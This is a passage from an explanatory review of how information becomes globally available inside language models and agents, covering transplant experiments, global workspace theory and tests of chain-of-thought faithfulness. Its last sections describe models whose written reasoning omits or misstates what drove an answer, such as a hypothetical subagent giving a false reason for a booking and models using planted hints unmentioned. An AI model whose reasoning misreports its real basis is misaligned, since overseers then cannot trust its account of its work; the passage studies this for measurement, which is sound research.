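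To study this, He and Wu built AFGW (Access-First Global Workspace), a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules. One module reads the records about who holds what, another reads the records about locations, and the other two have no records. For each token of an answer, the modules exchange messages over four rounds. The model mixes their messages according to learned weights and broadcasts the result to all four. This workspace is the only connection between modules, and the part that produces words cannot read it directly. Training rewarded only correct answers and did not specify what the messages should contain.

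### The four tests

The test of dependence sets every broadcast to zero. With the workspace on, the four main models answered 98% of the questions that required both kinds of record. With it off, their accuracy fell to between 21% and 27%. Accuracy on questions that needed only one kind fell by at most 2.3 percentage points, so general damage to the models does not explain the larger drop. The best possible guesser with access only to the answering module's own records would have scored 46% to 53% on the questions that required both. The models scored below that range without the workspace, so they relied on it more than the task required.

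Transplanting a message from a donor tests whether the message's content is used. The models gave the hybrid answer in 97.2% of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4% without intervention. They gave the donor's answer in 1.0% of cases and the original answer in 0.7%. Replacing a message with itself changed nothing, and neither did transplanting one in the last round, when no module would read it.

The test of mechanism asks how the message takes effect. The answering module searches its records with an internal query, which normally picks out Jeff's record. He and Wu suspected that the new message redirected this query to Bill's. They checked this with two interventions:

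- Restoration keeps the transplanted message but puts back the query from the original run. The original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the message needed the changed query to have its effect.
- Installation keeps the original message but inserts the query that the transplant had produced. This reproduced the output of the transplant in 2,047 of 2,048 cases, so the changed query was enough by itself.

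Random changes of the same size to the query preserved at least 93% of the transplant's effect. In a further check, the installed queries came from a run in which a third person, Cara, had the football. The models gave the answer for Cara in 572 of 586 cases, compared with 2 without the intervention. The query therefore identified a particular person, and the results did not come from a general disturbance.

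To test whether one message can serve several receivers, He and Wu trained two further models in which one module had information about who held each object and three others, the receivers, had information about people's locations, colours and access rights. A single transplanted message made all three receivers give their own hybrid answers in 84% of 1,024 trials, compared with 3% without intervention. Without a transplant, these models answered all three questions correctly about 85% of the time, so most failures probably reflect ordinary errors. The three receivers never jointly copied the donor's answers.

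### Checking the test on known cases

A test that always answered "recombination" would have produced the same 97%, so He and Wu built small reference networks whose structure forced them either to relay or to recombine. Both kinds answered every question correctly and depended on their channel, but the transplant identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

The main AFGW models could not easily have relayed an answer, because the module that sent the message had no access to the locations. In four other models, the sending module could read both kinds of record and could have worked out the whole answer. These models still gave the hybrid answer in 97% of cases, which suggests that they learned to recombine information even though their design did not require it.

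A small change in training can reverse this. He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their training data, again with a sender that could read everything. For one model, they randomly changed the receiver's records during training, so only the sender had reliable information. The table shows how both models performed on the same 512 questions.

| Measurement | Model with unreliable receiver records in training | Model with reliable records |
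|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 512 | 510 |
| Correct answers with the workspace off | 90 | 119 |
| Donor's answer after a standard patch | 512 | 512 |
| Donor's answer after the three-way transplant | 512 | 0 |
| Hybrid answer after the three-way transplant | 0 | 512 |

Accuracy, ablation and the standard patch do not distinguish the two models, but the three-way transplant shows that one relays and the other recombines. Four more models had unreliable receiver records in only a quarter of the relevant training examples, and they too mostly learned to relay. An engineer therefore cannot tell from a system's design which parts will do the reasoning.

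He and Wu also trained the networks mentioned earlier that hardly used their broadcast. A single module in these networks could read all the records, so nothing needed to pass between modules. Replacing the broadcast with a donor's did not change any of 2,048 outputs.

### When there is a second route

To imitate a system with a backup, He and Wu added a direct connection between the two modules that read records. During training they switched off the workspace in half the examples, so the models learned to work without it. They then tested two such models, which normally answered 364 and 363 of 512 questions correctly.

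The models had been using the content of the workspace, but ablating the workspace alone barely showed this because the second route largely compensated. The models lost only 22 and 6 correct answers when the workspace was set to zero, but 244 and 216 when both routes were disabled. The transplant produced 76 and 134 new hybrid answers, while random changes of the same size to the message produced only 3 and 2.

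The models lost 96 and 84 correct answers when the broadcast was replaced with one from another input, far more than when it was set to zero. Training had prepared them to work without a broadcast, but not to handle a misleading one.

Restoring the receiver's original query undid the effect of messages sent by either route, because messages on both routes acted through the same search of the receiver's records. The test of mechanism can therefore show where a module uses a piece of information without showing how the information got there.

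### A test in a pretrained model

He and Wu also applied the tests of content use and mechanism to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a general language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The model first answered a question by naming the owner of something. It then received a table of names and locker codes and had to find that person's code. The researchers replaced the internal state at the name with the state from a run with a different owner, but left the table unchanged. The hybrid answer was the new owner's code in the original table.

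The transplant raised the number of hybrid answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. In a transformer, the closest equivalent of AFGW's query is the attention pattern at the position where the model answers, which determines where in the table the model reads from. Restoring and installing these patterns both worked as predicted in 70 of the 72 cases that the transplant changed, compared with 2 of 72 for random patterns. Ablating the name only reduced the number of correct answers from 100 to 69, so the model had other ways to find the owner.

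The result shows that the method can work in a model not designed for it, although the transplant produced the hybrid answer in only 55% of cases. Only one process in this task, the locker code lookup, used the information, so the result is evidence of use but little evidence about global availability.

### How far the results reach

AFGW is far smaller than the models in current agents, and its designers decided which module would answer each type of question. The worlds consist of short, unambiguous records about four people, four objects and four places. The main models did generalize to worlds twice as large without further training. In those worlds, the transplant raised the rate of hybrid answers from 0.4% to 95%. That is encouraging, but the task was still a two-step lookup. Independent researchers have also had little time to repeat the experiments.

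Of the four tests, the test of breadth comes closest to measuring global availability, but its three receivers all do the same job of finding a person in a list and reading off a property. A stronger version would use more varied receivers and include a job they were not trained to do.

A low rate of hybrid answers, like a failed behavioural test, may reflect a lack of skill. With less training, AFGW gave the hybrid answer in only 61% to 73% of cases. But in 90% to 96% of cases, its output matched what it produced when He and Wu gave it the hybrid world directly, including its mistakes. Applying the method to a less reliable system requires the same comparison.

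### What a larger model or an agent would require

To use the protocol on a large model, an experimenter must know where the content travels. In the Qwen experiment, the location was obvious because the model had just written the name. A fact that the model infers without writing it down may be spread over several positions and layers, or exist in more than one copy, as in the lists of characters that Bogdan and Lindsey studied. Replacing one copy might then have little effect. The transplant can be used even if the content also travels by other routes, but it reveals only the use of content delivered through the replaced channel.

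The experimenter also needs inputs for which the receiver would give different answers depending on whether it ignored, relayed or recombined the content. This is fairly easy with invented records, but with real people and places the model may answer from what it already knows, and that answer may fit none of the three cases. To test mechanism, the experimenter must find where the receiver reads the content, and testing breadth requires doing this for several receivers. He and Wu suggest inserting a workspace like AFGW's between specialised parts of a pretrained transformer. This would provide known channels in a more capable system, but it would not show whether the unmodified model had a workspace of its own.

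Some of this is easier in an agent, where the messages between subagents are usually text that an engineer can read and transplant. If a subagent searches a database, the logs may also contain its queries, which would let an engineer restore an old query while keeping the new message. But AFGW is deterministic, while most agents sample their output and may take different steps on each run. An engineer would therefore have to run the agent many times with the transplant and many times without it. They would also have to check that the receiver had not already obtained the content from another file or an earlier message.

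## Broadcast, limited capacity, ignition and recurrence as architectural conditions

Testing whether an agent can use information in some tasks always leaves some doubt about whether it can use that information in others. Knowing how the system is built could reduce that doubt. If one shared channel carries all content to every consumer, an engineer has a reason to expect the information to be as usable in a new task as in the tested ones. Global workspace theory describes such a channel, but it also includes several features that availability may not require.

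### Four conditions and an unlimited blackboard

In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues derived indicators of consciousness from the main scientific theories, and an article on such indicators followed in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long restate the conditions for workspace theory, with slight modifications, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They wrote it for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious or have moral status.

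- **Modules:** several specialised subsystems work in parallel, and each can do sophisticated work by itself.
- **Bottleneck:** the subsystems connect to a workspace of limited capacity, so something has to select what enters.
- **Global broadcast:** whatever is in the workspace goes to all the modules.
- **Selection:** what enters next depends on what the workspace already holds, which lets the workspace steer the modules through a complex task.

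Workspace theory requires a bottleneck and selection of what enters the workspace, but information can be globally available without either. Suppose the travel agent's designer replaces the notes file with a blackboard of unlimited size. Every part of the agent can write on it, reads all of it before each step and reliably uses whatever its job requires. The flight leaves from Lyon, the totals are in euros, the email is in French and the supervisor can say where the traveller lives. The city is then globally available by both Block's definition and Chalmers's, even though the board has no bottleneck and nothing selects what goes on it.

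This argument depends heavily on the assumption that readers use the board's contents reliably. On a board with 10,000 lines, the email writer still has to find the one about Lyon, and Guo and colleagues found that distracting premises can reduce a model to guessing. If nothing limits what enters the board, the readers have to do the selecting. Availability needs some process that matches contents to jobs, but each reader can do this for itself, whatever else the board holds.

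Availability does not strictly need broadcast either, because a designer could build a separate route from each part to every other part. Four parts would need 12 one-way links, compared with eight if each part has one link to the board and one from it. Ten parts would need 90 links instead of 20, and an eleventh part would add 20 more instead of two. Broadcast is therefore the most practical way to make contents available for jobs nobody planned, and evidence of it supports predictions about such jobs.

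Global availability requires several consumers of the information, but they don't have to be modules that work in isolation. Butlin and his co-authors point out that "global" broadcast is harder to define in a system without modules, because many of its circuits would neither receive the broadcast nor belong to a module that does. They also allow that describing the human brain as modular may be an idealisation.

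### Broadcast in a model's weights

Dehaene and Naccache describe the J-space as a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else, whereas their theory predicts that the brain has workspace neurons with a particular anatomy. Evidence that the J-space is a broadcast channel therefore has to come from how the rest of the model responds to those directions. Some of this evidence is functional. For example, swapping "France" for "China" in the J-space changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language and continent.

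*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also looks for broadcast in the weights. To study how contents spread from layer to layer, Gurnee and colleagues applied each feed-forward network to single directions from the layer below and measured its response:

gain = size of the network's output for a direction ÷ median size of its output for random directions

Each J-lens vector stands for one token that the model might say. In roughly the first third of the model, these vectors have a gain of about 1, and the network treats them like random directions. Their gain then rises to about 10 and falls again in the final layers. The directions in which individual neurons write their output have a gain close to 1 throughout.

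The measurement was repeated with features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large dictionary of simpler parts. The features most closely aligned with the J-space had the highest gain, while the least aligned half stayed near the baseline. Gurnee and colleagues locate the workspace in the model's middle layers. In the early part of these workspace layers, the best-aligned features had even higher gain than the J-lens vectors. This suggests that the J-lens, which has only one vector per token, approximates the directions the model broadcasts.

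A strong response from the next network does not show that many circuits respond. But a separate analysis of the connections to individual neurons found that directions aligned with the J-space connect more strongly and more broadly than others. The gain measure also tests only one direction at a time, which Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge is a weakness, because the response in ordinary text may depend on what else the activations contain.

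To study how contents spread between token positions, researchers scored attention heads on how much they amplify J-lens vectors and how faithfully they copy them. A head is faithful if its output for the "dog" vector still resembles "dog" more than it resembles other words. The best 1% of heads in the workspace layers scored well above the best heads for each comparison set, including a rotated copy of the J-lens vectors that preserved all the angles between them.

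Switching these heads off changed the J-space more than it changed the output. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 words in the J-lens readout remained, compared with 86% after switching off randomly chosen heads from the same layers. The model's preferred next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. But the model's success rate at reporting an injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09, whereas switching off random heads did not lower it.

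That drop is good evidence that the selected heads carry concepts to the process that writes reports. The researchers injected the concept while the model read the user's message, and the model reported it in its reply, so the concept had to travel between positions. The result is weaker evidence that the heads carry concepts to other processes, such as those that reason or choose actions.

Butlin and his co-authors find the evidence on attention heads suggestive but inconclusive. The scores are averages, so a head could score well by copying only a fragment of the J-space, or by copying all of it imperfectly. They also have a more general concern about selection, because the J-lens picks out directions that affect what the model says later, and such directions are likely to have large effects inside the model too, perhaps by quite different mechanisms. They still consider the main finding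 far from trivial, because nobody could have predicted these directions' specific effects.

### Writing in, reading out and alignment

Amplification and copying concern how a content gets out of a workspace. It also has to get in, and a system can be good at both without sending out what it took in. Kanai (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory*, offers a way to measure this. The method treats a candidate workspace as one part of a network that exchanges signals with the rest:

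next state of the candidate = internal weights × current state + input weights × signals from the rest

signals to the rest = output weights × current state

Two properties follow from these equations. Reachability describes which internal states the rest of the network can produce in the candidate, and how strongly. Observability describes which differences between the candidate's internal states change its effect on the rest of the network. This is different from decodability, which describes what an outsider can recover with a probe.

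Kanai combines the two in a single product:

realised strength = capacity × alignment

Capacity is the strength the candidate would have if the directions that are easiest to write to were also the easiest to read from. Alignment is the fraction of that capacity the candidate achieves, from 0 to 1.

For example, an agent's notes file might have two fields, one for the traveller's home city and one for the budget. Each field has a write gain, which measures how strongly the parts of the agent can change the field, and a read gain, which measures how strongly the field changes those parts. The gains below are invented and cover a single step.

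| How the agent uses the file | City: write, read | Budget: write, read | Capacity | Alignment | Realised strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and reads both fields | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Mostly writes the city and reads the budget | 2, 0.1 | 0.1, 2 | 4.01 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Mostly uses only the city | 2, 2 | 0.1, 0.1 | 4.01 | 1 | 4.01 |

To get the realised strength, we multiply each field's write gain by its read gain and add the results. In the second row this gives 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.40. To get the capacity, we pair the largest write gain with the largest read gain, and the smallest with the smallest, whichever fields they belong to. This gives 2 × 2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 4.01, so the alignment is 0.40 ÷ 4.01, or about 0.10. An engineer who logged only the total amounts of writing and reading would think the file in the second row was heavily used, although hardly anything passes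 through it.

The third row has perfect alignment, but the file shares only one kind of content. Kanai therefore also calculates an effective number of independent routes, which is 2 in the first row and about 1.02 in the third. Another measure is how evenly the candidate connects different pairs of sources and receivers.

Kanai tested these measures on a simulated network of 64 nodes with a planted workspace of four nodes and several decoys. One decoy combined two nodes that mainly received signals with two that mainly sent them. It scored higher than the planted workspace, at 4.107 against 3.074, on a simpler measure that ignored what happened inside the candidate group. But the decoy's alignment was only 0.145, which reduced its capacity of 2.775 to a realised strength of 0.401. The planted workspace had an alignment of 0.978 and a realised strength of 3.616. Another decoy, a densely connected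 hub, was perfectly aligned but had only one effective route. The planted workspace ranked first among all 635,376 possible groups of four nodes on an overall index built from the measures.

In a preliminary analysis of recordings from four macaques, deep anaesthesia raised the capacity of four-site groups to 2.36 times its waking value and their realised strength to 2.13 times, while alignment fell to 0.91 times. Strong signalling through a shared channel is therefore weak evidence that the channel is well organised. The same caution applies to the tenfold amplification in Claude, which measures how strongly the next network responds to a direction but not whether earlier layers write to it.

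When this method is used to test agents, the experimenter has to choose the candidate, its boundary and the time scale in advance, and the results can depend on these choices. The method also measures influence in general rather than following a particular content, so a high score would not show, as a transplant can, that a message about Lyon is still about Lyon when the email writer uses it.

### How much the workspace holds

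Gurnee and colleagues estimated the capacity of the J-space by rebuilding the model's activations from J-lens vectors. They added vectors until the next one improved the match no more than a random direction would. This typically took about 25 vectors in the workspace layers. Together, they never explained more than 10% of the variation in the activations beyond what random directions explained, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

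Twenty-five vectors can represent fewer than 25 ideas, because a single word can bring up several related ones. After the model had read only "shark", its J-lens readout already included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of them ranked in the top 25 in at least one workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those read so far did, and the number did not grow as the list went on. In any single layer, only one or two ranked in the top 25.

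With lists from a single category, by contrast, nearly all 80 words appeared in the readout after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model cannot have been remembering those, so the readout must reflect the category as a whole. When a list changed from animals to colours, the first colour displaced most of the animals.

People can typically hold three or four items in working memory, and the J-space initially seemed large to Dehaene and Naccache by comparison. They suggested that the 25 vectors might describe several aspects of one object or scene, and that the J-space might hold a single "state of mind". They see the later list experiments as support for this view.

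Butlin and his co-authors are less sure that the count can establish a limit. They distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical W-space, which would contain exactly the representations that work as a workspace. The W-space might have one representation of a dog, while the tokens "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" each have their own vector in the J-space. The W-space might also represent concepts that have no single token, such as a sheepdog, or a dog as the one doing something. The J-lens could therefore count some concepts several times and miss others.

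The list experiment also measures only what appears in a readout. A word that has dropped out of the top 25 is still in the prompt, where attention can reach it. The model may have only a handful of unrelated contents active at one step, but it can look up any of the thousands of words in a long prompt. The city can therefore leave the J-space and still be available, if the model retrieves it when a task depends on it.

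The smaller capacity should matter most when a task needs many contents at once. Claude did arithmetic less well while holding a concept in mind, which is one sign of this, although Gurnee and colleagues found that it could hold two concepts in mind at the same token position. An engineer could test the travel agent for a similar limit by asking it to choose one flight that satisfies two, four, eight or twelve unrelated constraints, without writing out any steps. If the agent can satisfy each constraint alone but its accuracy falls sharply beyond about six, this would suggest that the limit in the readout also applies to how many contents the agent can use at once. To rule out a general problem with long prompts, the engineer would compare these results with those from prompts of the same length in which most of the constraints do not affect the choice.

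### Ignition

Ignition is Dehaene and Naccache's term for the abrupt entry of information into the workspace. When a stimulus is strong enough, brain activity becomes sustained and widespread after about a quarter of a second. A stimulus at the threshold only sometimes triggers this state, so the responses fall into two groups with little in between.

Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar by giving Claude ambiguous words. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", the researchers filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, which are the vectors that enter the first layer:

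mixed embedding = (1 − α) × embedding of country B + α × embedding of country A

They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences, and raised α from 0 to 1. At each layer they measured how far the activation had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A. In the early layers it moved roughly in proportion to α. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to its value for B until α reached a threshold, then switched sharply to its value for A.

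Several other measurements put the start of the workspace at about the same depth. For example, the J-lens readout begins to concentrate on a few words there and to keep the same words from one position to the next. Those measurements all depend on the J-lens, which might work badly in early layers. The main measurement of the mixed words does not use the J-lens, so it gives independent evidence that something changes at that depth, though it doesn't rule out an earlier workspace that the J-lens fails to detect.

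In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the evidence did not establish that information enters the workspace abruptly and through competition. They now accept that the later layers settle on one of the two countries, but still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated". To test for it, they propose showing a model an image at increasing levels of contrast. If ignition occurs, the early layers should respond more and more strongly, while the J-space should switch on at a threshold.

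This proposal would test whether a faint content stays out of the workspace until it is strong enough. The experiment with mixed words does not test this, because as α rises, the evidence for one country grows while the evidence for the other shrinks, so the model always has a country to represent. The experiment shows only that the model chooses between two interpretations. Sharp boundaries between interpretations may also be common in neural networks. Janiak and colleagues, whom Gurnee and colleagues cite, found that representations in middle layers stay stable over a range of inputs and then change abruptly.

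The comparison with threshold stimuli in the brain is also imperfect, because there the same stimulus produces different results on different trials. A transformer normally computes the same activations each time it reads the same input. Gurnee and colleagues found that responses to the most ambiguous mixtures fell into two groups, but the groups came from different sentences.

Kanai suggests that ignition is a rapid rise in alignment. The capacity to receive and send information would already exist, but little would pass through until the receiving and sending directions matched. In one simulation, the capacity was present throughout, and the realised strength rose from near zero when a change of context opened an internal route. On this account, ignition is a change in what the rest of the system can use, and a signal could become much stronger without that change.

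Availability does not require ignition, since information could influence many consumers slightly when its representation is weak and more as it strengthens. But ignition would make availability easier to measure. An experimenter could gradually strengthen the representation of "Lyon" inside a model and record its effect on the choice of airport, currency and language. If all three effects jumped at the same strength, the representation would probably be reaching those choices through a common gate. If they rose at different strengths, any single measure of how broadly the information was available would depend heavily on the strength tested.

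### Recurrence

The brain's workspace depends on signals travelling back and forth between distant areas. These loops keep a content active and let areas that processed it early respond to what happened later. Within one pass through a transformer, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Dehaene and Naccache consider this a key difference between Claude and the brain. It also makes it hard for a single pass to meet Kanai's definition, which distinguishes a workspace from a one-way chain by whether the same specialist systems can both write to it and read from it.

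One reply is that successive layers can partly substitute for successive steps in time. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens readout showed the intermediate results in the order of the calculation. The number 21 first ranked top at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 ranked top only in the final layers. Dehaene and Naccache also cite researchers who regard a stack of layers as equivalent to a recurrent network. But a stack has a fixed number of layers, which limits how long a calculation the model can carry out in a single pass. The layers also have different weights, so a later layer cannot repeat an earlier layer's computation on a new result.

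This restricts what "global" can mean inside a model. Suppose the email writer works out from a description of two rivers that the traveller lives in Lyon, and this result first appears halfway up the model. Only the upper half can use it at that position. If the association between Lyon and French were stored only in the lower half, the model could state the city but could not derive the language from it in that pass. An experimenter who swaps in a different city at every layer might miss this problem, because the swap would also supply the new city to layers that normally never receive it.

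The other reply is that the whole system does contain a loop, because the model reads back each token it has produced. However, each token carries much less information than the internal state that produced it, and information about the city returns through this loop only if the model's words name or imply the city.

Recurrent loops in the brain have at least two functions. They keep a content active after the stimulus has gone, which a transformer doesn't need because it can attend to earlier positions. They also return results to earlier processes, which a transformer can do only by generating a token and reading it back as input. Availability therefore requires that a content can reach the processes that need it while they can still act on it, with or without recurrence. Some processes in a transformer can't receive the content until the next token at the earliest.

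Dehaene and Naccache also mention that a transformer does nothing until it receives an input, so it cannot reproduce the spontaneous activity that distinguishes a waking brain from one under anaesthesia. This may matter for whether a system is conscious, but an agent that is idle between requests can still have information globally available whenever it runs.

### One stream or many

Whether these findings amount to a workspace depends on how much the word implies. Butlin and his co-authors separate three claims, each stronger than the one before:

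- **Privileged set:** some of the model's representations can be reported and used flexibly.
- **Privileged stream:** those representations also belong together, for example because the same mechanisms control what enters and how it affects other processes.
- **Workspace:** the stream also has the structure that workspace theory describes, with modules and a broadcast to all of them.

Butlin and his co-authors think the evidence for a privileged set is strong. For a stream, they see encouraging signs in the apparent capacity limit, in the way one step of reasoning leads to the next, and in the attention heads that copy J-space contents. But nobody has explained how contents enter the J-space, and without that it is hard to tell whether the current contents influence what comes next. As for a workspace in the full sense, Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of separate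 modules outside the J-space. Butlin and his co-authors do not object to the name "global workspace", but they stress that the structure it refers to here differs from the one in the traditional theory.

The difference between a set and a stream affects how availability should be tested. Butlin and his co-authors imagine a model in which some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, each through its own mechanisms. Every one of them might pass a test of availability, but showing that the traveller's city is available would be little evidence that the budget is too, so an engineer would have to test each kind of content separately. If both used the same mechanisms, success with one would be evidence about the other. One way to check for a shared mechanism is to disable a suspected one, such as the copying heads, and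 see whether many kinds of content become unavailable together.

Global workspace theory is also less definite than the four conditions suggest. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Does Global Workspace Theory Solve the Question of AI Consciousness?*, describes it as a family of theories. In Dehaene's version, information either enters the workspace fully or not at all, while in Dennett's it has "fame", which comes in degrees and needs no single workspace. Schwitzgebel gives examples that seem to favour Dennett. As we walk, for instance, we adjust our posture using many sources of information that we can't fully report. Defenders of ignition can reply that such cases are unusual, or that unconscious processes also exchange some information directly.

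If the traveller's city reaches two of four consumers, it is moderately famous on Dennett's view but probably outside the workspace on Dehaene's. An assessor can measure availability without settling this, but must choose which version of the theory to apply before saying whether the agent has a global workspace.

Schwitzgebel also questions whether being in the workspace and being conscious always go together, even in people. We may constantly feel our feet in our shoes without that feeling influencing much else, and a speaker's wish to impress colleagues might shape a whole talk without being in the speaker's conscious thoughts. A theorist could exclude the second case by requiring that people be able to introspect on whatever is in the workspace, but Schwitzgebel argues that this would turn the theory into a different one. The speaker's wish has broad effects but may never be reported,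 so we can't infer from those effects that the speaker could state it.

His main objection is that even if workspace theory is true of all vertebrates, this would not show that it holds for systems built very differently, such as octopuses, whose nervous systems are spread through their bodies, or AI systems. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), a draft of a short book, he lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness and argues that we do not know which of them are. The ten include access and flexible integration, which is the ability of a content to interact with other thoughts.

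This objection does not affect claims about availability, which need no universal theory of consciousness. But separating access from flexible integration is useful for testing agents. An email writer might use the traveller's city to choose a language and the budget to choose which hotels to mention, but be unable to combine the two to work out whether the traveller can afford a taxi home from the airport. Separate tests would show that both contents are available, but only a task that needs them together would show that the writer cannot combine them.

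## Written reasoning in a scratchpad

When a language model writes out its reasoning, every later step can read the text. Once an agent writing an email has written "The traveller lives in Lyon", one step can use the city to choose a language and another can use it to convert a price. Programs in a blackboard system share results in much the same way.

An agent can read its scratchpad text only while its code keeps that text in the prompt, and even then, a line may have no effect on later steps. A scratchpad works as a workspace for a piece of information if that information gets into the text, stays there and affects several kinds of later step.

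### How writing and use come apart

A model can write something in its scratchpad and then not use it. Suppose the email writer's scratchpad contains "She lives in Lyon, so I should write in French", but the email comes out in English. If the email is in French, it is harder to notice that the model didn't use the note, because it might have chosen French anyway from an old message in the prompt.

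An agent can also use information that it doesn't write in its scratchpad. The flight subagent has the note about Lyon in its prompt. It compares only departure times in its scratchpad, then books a flight from Lyon. If an engineer changes the note to Manchester, the subagent still writes only about departure times, but it books a flight from Manchester.

Finally, an agent can use a piece of information but misdescribe its role in the scratchpad. The subagent might write that it chose Lyon because the fare was the lowest, when it would have booked from Lyon at almost any price.

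Researchers usually discuss all three under the term "faithfulness". A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness is a stricter condition than availability, because a scratchpad can supply the city to every later step and still contain a false explanation of why the agent chose a flight.

| Test | What the experimenter does | Dissociation it can detect | What can mislead |
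|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | Stops the text early and demands an answer | Written but unused | The model may use the text but manage without it |
| Inserting an error | Alters one step and lets the model continue | Written but unused | The model may notice the error and correct it |
| Filler | Replaces the text with dots | Written but unused, if the answer stays the same; used but unwritten, if dots raise accuracy | Rows of dots are unlike the text in training |
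| Paraphrasing | Rewords the text and keeps its meaning | Used but unwritten, if the wording carried hidden information | The new wording may preserve the hidden information |
| Resampling | Regenerates the text many times from one sentence onwards | Written but unused, for single sentences | The removed idea may return later |
| Planting a hint | Adds a hint to the prompt and looks for it in the text | Used but unwritten, or misdescribed if the text gives another reason | An omission can look like a false explanation |

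### Early experiments on editing the text

Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the first four tests as a set in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They used a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains were short, averaging four sentences.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning. The model continued from the altered figure, got 6%, and picked 4.67% because 6% was not among the options. The question still said 24%, so the model had relied on its scratchpad instead of the question.

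The table gives results for four of the tasks. The two middle columns show the fraction of answers that differed from the original, averaged over the points where the researchers cut or altered the text.

| Task | Answer changed by cutting | Answer changed by an error | Accuracy without and with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28%, 43% |
| Logic questions (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42%, 43% |
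| Text completion (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71%, 66% |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96%, 96% |

On the science questions, the model mostly didn't use its written reasoning, probably because it could already answer them. More surprisingly, its answers to the logic questions depended on the reasoning even though the reasoning barely improved its accuracy. On text completion, the reasoning lowered its accuracy. A gain in accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a model uses what it writes.

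Replacing the reasoning with dots did not raise accuracy on any task, even with as many dots as the longest chain had tokens. Paraphrasing the reasoning hardly changed accuracy. This model, at least, did not seem to use the extra tokens for computation it didn't write out, or to store information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks. That fits the science results, since a model that can solve a problem in a single pass relies less on its written reasoning.

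All four tests measure only one use of the information, the final answer. To find out whether a scratchpad makes information globally available, an engineer could change "Lyon" to "Manchester" in the email writer's scratchpad and leave the note in the prompt unchanged. Suppose the email's language then matches the scratchpad in 90% of runs and its currency in 85%, but the suggested taxi company is still one in Lyon in 95%. The email writer would then be using the scratchpad for the language and currency, but the original note for the taxi company. If the engineer had checked only the taxi company, the city in the scratchpad would have seemed to have no effect.

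### Which sentences matter

Current reasoning models write far longer chains, and cutting a 150-sentence chain at one point reveals little about its individual sentences. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the effect of each sentence separately. They took ten difficult mathematics questions that a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. For each question they analysed one correct and one incorrect chain, with an average length of 144 sentences.

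They first stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer at once, 100 times. By this measure, sentences that carried out calculations mattered most. But a calculation may follow inevitably from an earlier decision, in which case the decision deserves the credit. So they also regenerated the rest of the chain 100 times from each sentence, and kept the runs in which the replacement had a different meaning:

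importance = divergence between the final answers after a different sentence and the final answers after the original sentence

The divergence is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and it grows as the distributions become more different. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those in which the model reversed an earlier step, now ranked above calculations.

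For example, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by counting four for each of the five digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three binary digits. Once the model is counting four per digit, multiplying five by four adds little, but a sentence that sends it back to check the first digit could change the result.

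Bogdan and colleagues also looked for broadcasting in the text. They identified "receiver heads", attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and found that these heads tend to focus on the same ones. The average correlation was 0.60 between the 16 most selective heads but 0.45 between randomly chosen heads, so much of the agreement is not specific to receiver heads. Sentences that received more attention from receiver heads also tended to have larger effects on later sentences, but the correlation was only 0.22.

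Blocking all attention to a sentence gives more direct evidence of use, because it shows what changes when later steps cannot attend to it. The effects of blocking agreed with those of resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but again only weakly. The average correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected because blocking isolates the direct influence of one sentence on another, while resampling also includes the effects of everything in between.

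Resampling can also make an important sentence seem unimportant. If an engineer deletes "She lives in Lyon" and the model writes the same thing two lines later, the answer will not change. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls this tendency to reappear "resilience" and measures it by how many times an experimenter must intervene to keep an idea out. It then calculates importance from runs in which the idea never reappears. This correction may be large when the information is also in the prompt.

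### Planted hints

An experimenter can add a hint to the prompt to be certain that the model was given a specific piece of information. The model first answers a multiple-choice question without the hint, then answers the same question with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If it switches to C and its reasoning never mentions the professor, it probably used the hint without writing it down.

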